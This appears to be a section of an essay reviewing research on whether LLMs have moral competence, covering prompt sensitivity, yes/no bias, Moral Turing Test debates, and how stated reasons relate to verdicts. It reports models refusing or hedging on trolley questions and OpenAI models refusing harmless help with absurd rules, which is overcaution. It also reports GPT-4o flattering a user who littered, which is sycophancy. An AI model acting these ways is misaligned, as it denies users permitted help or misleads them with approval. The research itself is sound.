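Prompt sensitivity is the degree to which a model's answer changes when a question is reworded without changing its meaning, and it can be extreme. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated an experiment on the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The original prompt named the problem, included the question "Should I pull the lever?" and required a yes or no answer. GPT-4o answered yes 14% of the time, and in most of the other cases it refused or gave no clear answer. When the question was instead whether pulling the lever was "morally permissible", it answered yes 99% of the time.

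Those two questions differ slightly in meaning, because an act can be permissible without being what one should do. Himmelreich attributes the low figure to safety refusals triggered by the request for personal advice. But GPT-4o answered yes every time when another version of the prompt changed only the opening, describing the scenario instead of naming it, so the request for advice can't be the whole explanation. This comparison is also the more troubling one, since spelling out a famous problem shouldn't change anybody's answer to it.

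Results varied even with identical wording. The same version of GPT-4o said yes to the original prompt 30% of the time on 5 March 2026 and 14% of the time nine days later. OpenAI may have changed the safety filters that operate outside the model, but Himmelreich could not confirm this.

GPT-4o said no at least 97% of the time under all four wordings of a related dilemma, about pushing a person off a footbridge to stop the trolley, so how much wording matters evidently depends on the case.

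Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, studied this on a larger scale. They re-examined a study by Takemoto that asked several models whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Takemoto's program had distributed the options unevenly between the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2". The choice that favoured pets over humans, for example, appeared about three times as often under "Case 1", so a model that always picked "Case 1" would have seemed to favour pets. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 did strongly favour particular labels, and changing them to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed nearly all its apparent preferences.

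The researchers corrected the imbalance and presented each dilemma to four open models in sixteen formats, with small changes to labels, order and punctuation. The most consistent model, a much larger Llama, made the same choice in all sixteen formats for only 12.6% of the dilemmas. This standard is severe, because a single deviation counts as failure, and a model guessing at random would meet it about once in 33,000 cases. Still, at least one trivial change altered the Llama model's choice on most of these dilemmas.

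The large model did far better when one option killed people and the other killed nobody. On average, it chose correctly in 99% of these cases with the original labels and 94% with letters. The five moral transgressions in the 2024 study were closer to these easy cases than to real dilemmas, so GPT-4 would probably condemn an armed robbery however anyone phrased the question. Its verdicts on wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, or on a man wearing a skirt to work, might be less stable, since people disagree about whether such things are wrong at all.

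The wording of a yes-or-no question can also change a model's advice. In *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, Dolan (2025) reports a study by Cheung and colleagues, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In moral dilemmas, LLMs favoured inaction over action and answered "no" more often than "yes", even when two versions of a situation were logically identical. A model biased towards "no" might tell someone who asks whether to report a cheating colleague not to report them, and tell someone who asks whether to keep quiet not to keep quiet.

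A bias towards "no" need not be a moral leaning, however. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) attributes it partly to the order and wording of the possible answers. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models leaned towards "no" whether it expressed agreement or disagreement with the question. Replacing neutral options A and B with "yes" and "no" in English raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. The bias seems to be towards the word itself, although the models tested were from an older generation. Order mattered less in Himmelreich's trolley experiment, where putting "No" before "Yes" left GPT-4o's rate of yes answers at 14%.

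None of this directly contradicts the 2024 finding. These experiments mostly forced models to choose between two options, whereas Aharoni's participants judged short explanations. A model can change its verdict and defend the new one just as well, and in Landes and colleagues' experiments GPT-4o argued persuasively for both sides. Prompt sensitivity therefore matters less for the ratings than for the worry that people will trust chatbots uncritically. Somebody who asks a chatbot one question sees one confident answer and cannot tell that a slightly different question would have produced the opposite advice.

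### Other readers and newer models

The readers in the 2024 study were American, and the student writers also came from a Western population. Aharoni and colleagues note that GPT-4's training data may over-represent Western political views. This shared background made the comparison fairer, but it limits how far the result generalises. Half the scenarios concerned social conventions, and eating with one's fingers in a restaurant is ordinary in much of the world. An explanation that appeals to personal autonomy might also impress readers less in places where duties to family or community matter more. Zhang and Zhao's study had Chinese participants, but it didn't test this because they didn't compare a machine's explanations with a person's.

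The age of the models also limits how far the findings generalise. Garcia and colleagues' article came out in August 2026, but they collected their data between February and May 2024, using models older than GPT-4. They say that researchers should repeat their tests on newer systems, whose moral explanations have become much better. Such systems would be unlikely to lose to the same undergraduates. It is harder to predict whether readers would still recognise the machine, because the later of the two models in the study was easier to spot, even though it was also the one whose answers people clearly preferred in personal dilemmas.

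## Whether high ratings show moral competence

Better sampling would give stronger evidence that readers prefer a model's moral explanations, but not that the explanations are correct or that the model has moral competence. Reports of the 2024 study often merge these three claims, though one can be true without the others. People may like what a flatterer says even when it is wrong, and a parrot can learn to say "robbery is wrong" without understanding it. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *Discerning What Matters* with a machine that perfectly predicts how people answer maths questions. It would repeat their mistakes, such as assuming that division always makes numbers smaller, so it would not be good at maths, however many people agreed with it.

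Aharoni and colleagues measured only preference. Their scenarios would have been a poor test of correctness anyway, because almost everyone agrees that it is wrong to rob someone at gunpoint or punch a delivery boy. The conventional cases leave a little more room for error, since it would be a mistake to judge wearing a T-shirt to a funeral as harshly as a robbery. The researchers write that GPT-4 could draw this distinction, but they report no scores for it.

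Even specialists sometimes conclude more from the study than this. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, cite it to support the claim that training has made moral reasoning, of "a certain kind and degree", a solved problem. Their own experiments provide much better evidence because they don't depend on what readers like.

### The case for judging by behaviour

Aharoni and colleagues summarise Turing as holding that a machine is intelligent, for all practical purposes, if its output matches or exceeds a human's. The same reasoning has some appeal in ethics. We can't look inside other people's minds, so we decide whether a colleague has good moral judgement from what they say and do, and it seems unfair to demand more of a machine.

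In *The Moral Turing Test* (2024), Bohn defends the test as a good sufficient test of whether an AI can act morally, meaning that passing would show that it can but failing would prove nothing. A machine that failed only because its answers were conspicuously better than a person's would not count against the theory. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot criticised the argument in the same journal, and Bohn replied with *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test* (2025).

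One can fully accept a behavioural standard for moral competence and still deny that this experiment met it. Passing Turing's test is impressive because the judge can ask anything and follow up on the reply. Aharoni's judges could not question GPT-4, and it still failed the ordinary test of passing as human. Nobody would choose a guardian for their children on the basis of ten paragraphs about topics such as robbery and table manners.

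In *Black Box Deployed*, Brophy (2025) also wants to judge LLMs by how they function, because they are too opaque for older criteria that assumed a transparent design. But Brophy proposes ten criteria, including sensitivity to context, and readers' approval would not show that an LLM meets them.

Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, is more confident. He told Scientific American, in an article about the comparisons with Appiah, that LLMs reason about morality "way better" than the average person does. He said this is because a person can read only so many books and have so many experiences, while an LLM "basically knows the Internet". He doesn't think LLMs' lack of emotion or self-consciousness has stopped them from giving reasonable answers.

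The broad training that impresses Hagendorff plausibly helps a model recognise the considerations that bear on a case, which is one part of moral competence. It is less clear that it helps the model weigh them. It also makes it harder to tell whether good answers come from judgement or recall, since a model trained on the internet has been trained on the standard dilemmas and what philosophers have written about them. Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, and his co-authors treat this as a reason to distrust existing tests, according to UAB Reporter (2026).

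### Psychopaths, bullshit and talk without action

Aharoni and colleagues doubt that GPT-4 has moral intelligence. They point out that criminal psychopaths can also tell moral transgressions from conventional ones, as Aharoni found in earlier research. They add that readers rated GPT-4 highly for rationality and intelligence but not for emotion or compassion, which reminds them of the saying that psychopaths "know the words but not the music".

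The point about the distinction is sound, because if psychopaths can draw it, drawing it can't be enough for full moral competence. The point about compassion is much weaker. Readers compared GPT-4 with the students and rated the two level on compassion, so if GPT-4's rating is a sign of psychopathy, the students' rating is too.

The comparison with psychopaths also gives some support to the other side. We usually fault psychopaths for not caring about right and wrong, not for being unable to tell the difference. Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, calls the ability to recognise and understand reasons analytical competence, and the disposition to act on them practical competence. A psychopath might have analytical competence, and so might GPT-4. For someone who only wants advice, that could be most of what matters, provided the adviser has no motive to mislead them.

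Aharoni and colleagues also compare LLM output to bullshit, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech meant to persuade without regard for its truth. They suggest that LLMs often produce it because the models appear to understand and have to answer every prompt. Their example is the lawyers who submitted briefs citing cases that a chatbot had made up.

High ratings don't refute the charge that GPT-4's moral explanations are bullshit, because convincing bullshit also gets high ratings. But they don't support the charge either. Bullshit can be true, and the word describes how someone arrived at a statement, not how good the statement is. To prove the charge, researchers would have to show that the reasons a model gives have little to do with the verdicts it reaches.

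According to Thomas and Hussain, Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz argue that a Moral Turing Test is insufficient unless it looks at how a machine performs morally significant actions. This contradicts Bohn, who thinks passing the test would show that an AI can act morally. I think which view is better depends on what the AI is for.

Saying the right things is weak evidence that an agent able to spend money or send emails will act well. This objection has much less force against a chatbot that only gives advice, because giving advice is its morally significant action, so what matters is the quality of that advice.

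Gary Marcus doubts that crowds can judge moral competence. He told Scientific American that ethical dilemmas typically have no straightforward right answer, and that someone reading quickly might have trouble accepting a reply to which Appiah had given "long and earnest thought". His objection applies more to the advice-column studies than to Aharoni's, because people can condemn an armed robbery without much thought. But getting such easy cases right is little evidence of moral competence.

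### Noticing what matters

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of LLMs. All but one asked models for verdicts, and 52 compared those verdicts with a reference standard, such as the opinions of crowd workers. Only seven, including Aharoni's, used a form of Moral Turing Test.

The reviewers mainly object that almost all the papers used ready-made cases, in which someone had already picked out the morally relevant facts. They describe this as doing 99% of the work for the model. Aharoni's robbery scenario is such a case, because every detail in it bears on the verdict.

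Kilov and colleagues tested how models do without this help. They began with 12 published scenarios and asked six models and a group of lay people to identify the relevant features, weigh them, attach reasons to them, reach a conclusion and say what else they would want to know. Another 590 people compared the answers in pairs. No model did worse than the lay writers on any of the five tasks, although the researchers used only the best human answer to each scenario. GPT-4o did best at identifying relevant features, and readers would choose its list over the human one an estimated 58% of the time.

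The researchers then wrote 12 new scenarios that mixed relevant details with irrelevant ones and avoided loaded words. This time, three of the six models did worse than lay people at identifying the relevant details. The weakest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, would win about 41% of comparisons with lay people. The article calls this "a striking reversal", which is rather strong, since the other three models, including GPT-4o, did about as well as the lay writers. The new scenarios differed from the old ones in several ways, so the irrelevant details may not explain the whole change.

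This second experiment included answers by professional philosophers, and readers rated them no higher than lay people's answers. Kilov and colleagues infer that the lay writers reasoned about as well as the philosophers. It could equally be that lay readers don't recognise expert reasoning, as Marcus would expect. Lazar, who worked on the experiment, has since written that irrelevant factors such as length and style often sway such ratings.

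Lazar also describes a larger test that makes the 2025 result look out of date. It used 1,000 generated cases and no human raters. Models listed the morally relevant features of each case, first without distractions and then with them, such as irrelevant details or a surrounding chat transcript. The lists largely matched, and Lazar concludes that the models "see right through the noise". This is good evidence that newer models are hard to distract, but weaker evidence that they pick out the right features, because a model that missed the same consideration both times would still look consistent. Lazar acknowledges that the test may be too easy, although a very small model failed it badly.

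### Knowing the considerations and using them

Zhu and Lazar's evidence comes from MoReBench, a set of dilemmas for which philosophers wrote rubrics listing the points a good analysis should cover. The best models had scored only around 60% to 75% when they analysed the dilemmas freely. Zhu and Lazar thought it unfair to compare these analyses with the rubrics, because no sensible answer includes every relevant point. They instead had the models write rubrics for a sample of 100 cases and measured how much of each human rubric the models' rubrics covered.

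| Model | Human rubric covered by the model's rubric | Score for the model's free analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

Part of the models' original shortfall came from the rubrics used to score them. Zhu and Lazar found that 44% of the human rubrics broke the benchmark's rule that rubrics should be general, and that rewriting them raised the models' scores by 18 points on average.

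The small models make the main result harder to interpret. LLaMA 3.1 8B covered more of the philosophers' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, but its free analyses scored 18 points lower. If covering the points showed moral competence, a small and fairly old model would be about as competent as the best ones. It seems more likely that most models can list many considerations but differ in how they use them. Zhu and Lazar accept that writing a rubric shows what a model knows, and that organising that knowledge into a reasonable answer is a separate ability. Their experiment is therefore strong evidence that LLMs can recognise moral considerations, but weaker evidence that they can weigh them.

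Lazar also describes later studies in which models clearly failed. In one, users asked for help getting around rules that were unjust, illegitimate or absurd, when helping would harm nobody. OpenAI's models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not the rule deserved to be obeyed. Claude and Gemini were better at telling the difference. Lazar blames the way companies train the models, not a lack of ability, which would make this a failure of practical competence. Readers rating short explanations of why robbery is wrong would not see this failure.

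### Whether the stated reasons do any work

None of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues reviewed checked whether a model's justifications were the real basis of its verdicts. Supporting the charge of bullshit requires that evidence. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) come closer to providing it in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*. They collected more than 600 answers from 13 LLMs to six classic dilemmas and had other LLMs classify the reasoning by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. The lowest stages concern punishment and self-interest, the middle ones social expectations and rules, and the highest abstract principles.

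The two highest stages accounted for 86% of the models' answers, compared with roughly 20% for people. About half of human reasoning falls in stage 4, which concerns rules and social order, but only 10% of the models' answers fell there. Changing the prompt or the dilemma made little difference. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", by which they mean that training has taught the models how mature moral reasoning sounds without the development that normally produces it.

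The unusual distribution of stages doesn't establish that the models reason badly. A calculator does arithmetic correctly without first making a child's mistakes, and a machine need not pass through the human stages to reason well. A moral philosopher might also appeal to abstract principles in all six dilemmas. The researchers describe the models' answers to different dilemmas as "logically indistinguishable", but they measured the stage of each answer, and two different arguments can belong to the same stage.

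Kasat and colleagues' more relevant finding is that some models gave high-stage reasons for choices that the researchers associated with lower stages. If a model's reasons really don't match its choices, its explanations are a poor guide to how it decides. But Kohlberg's stages classify reasons rather than choices, and people at any stage can defend either option in his best-known dilemma, about a man who could steal a drug to save his dying wife. Reasons and choices were also fairly strongly associated across all the models. The researchers acknowledge that behaviour alone can't show whether LLMs genuinely reason about morality.

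Their account of training is useful even if the ventriloquism claim goes too far. Developers commonly train LLMs on human ratings, and answers that invoke rights and universal principles tend to earn high ones. GPT-4 used such language when it appealed to the robbery victim's rights. If training had already selected for answers that people approve of, GPT-4 would likely have earned high approval in the 2024 study whether or not it had any moral competence.

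### When people prefer worse advice

People can also approve of bad advice. Myra Cheng, a doctoral candidate in computer science, led a 2026 study in *Science* of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. The Decoder describes one case in which someone asked whether it had been all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply on Reddit was that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and criticised the park.

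In the study's experiments, a single flattering reply made people less willing to apologise, but they still trusted and preferred the flattering models. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When AI Agrees Too Easily, It May Be Changing How We Think*, the researchers argue that such replies can reinforce flawed reasoning and make people less accountable for their actions.

Flattery can't explain the 2024 ratings, because Aharoni's participants were reading about strangers' misdeeds. But people who ask a chatbot for moral advice are often asking about their own conduct. They may prefer answers that excuse them, so their ratings would be an especially bad measure of whether the advice is correct.

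### What a test of competence would need

In a 2026 *Nature* article, Haas, May and other researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities describe what better evidence would look like. They distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarises their central worry as a "facsimile problem": a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without any stable commitments underneath.

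To get around this, they propose questions that a model can't have seen before. One example involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. They also want researchers to change one detail of a case at a time and see whether the answer changes when it should. May explains in UAB Reporter that lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party. Whether the lie happens on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference.

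Aharoni's scenarios would be easy to adapt in this way. The verdict on the mourner should change if the dead man had asked everyone to come to his funeral in a T-shirt, but not if the funeral took place in spring instead of autumn. A model that got such variations right across many unfamiliar cases, however the researchers worded them, would be hard to dismiss as a mimic. This is still a behavioural test, so it doesn't refute Bohn's general approach, and passing it would make his inference more convincing.

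May doesn't believe that current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. Lazar thinks current systems are much closer to some aspects of it than most people suppose. They disagree partly about what "moral competence" means. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that LLMs lack moral competence if it requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. If it only requires recognising and weighing what is morally relevant, experiments can show how much of it a model has if they vary the cases and examine the reasons, which the 2024 study did not do.
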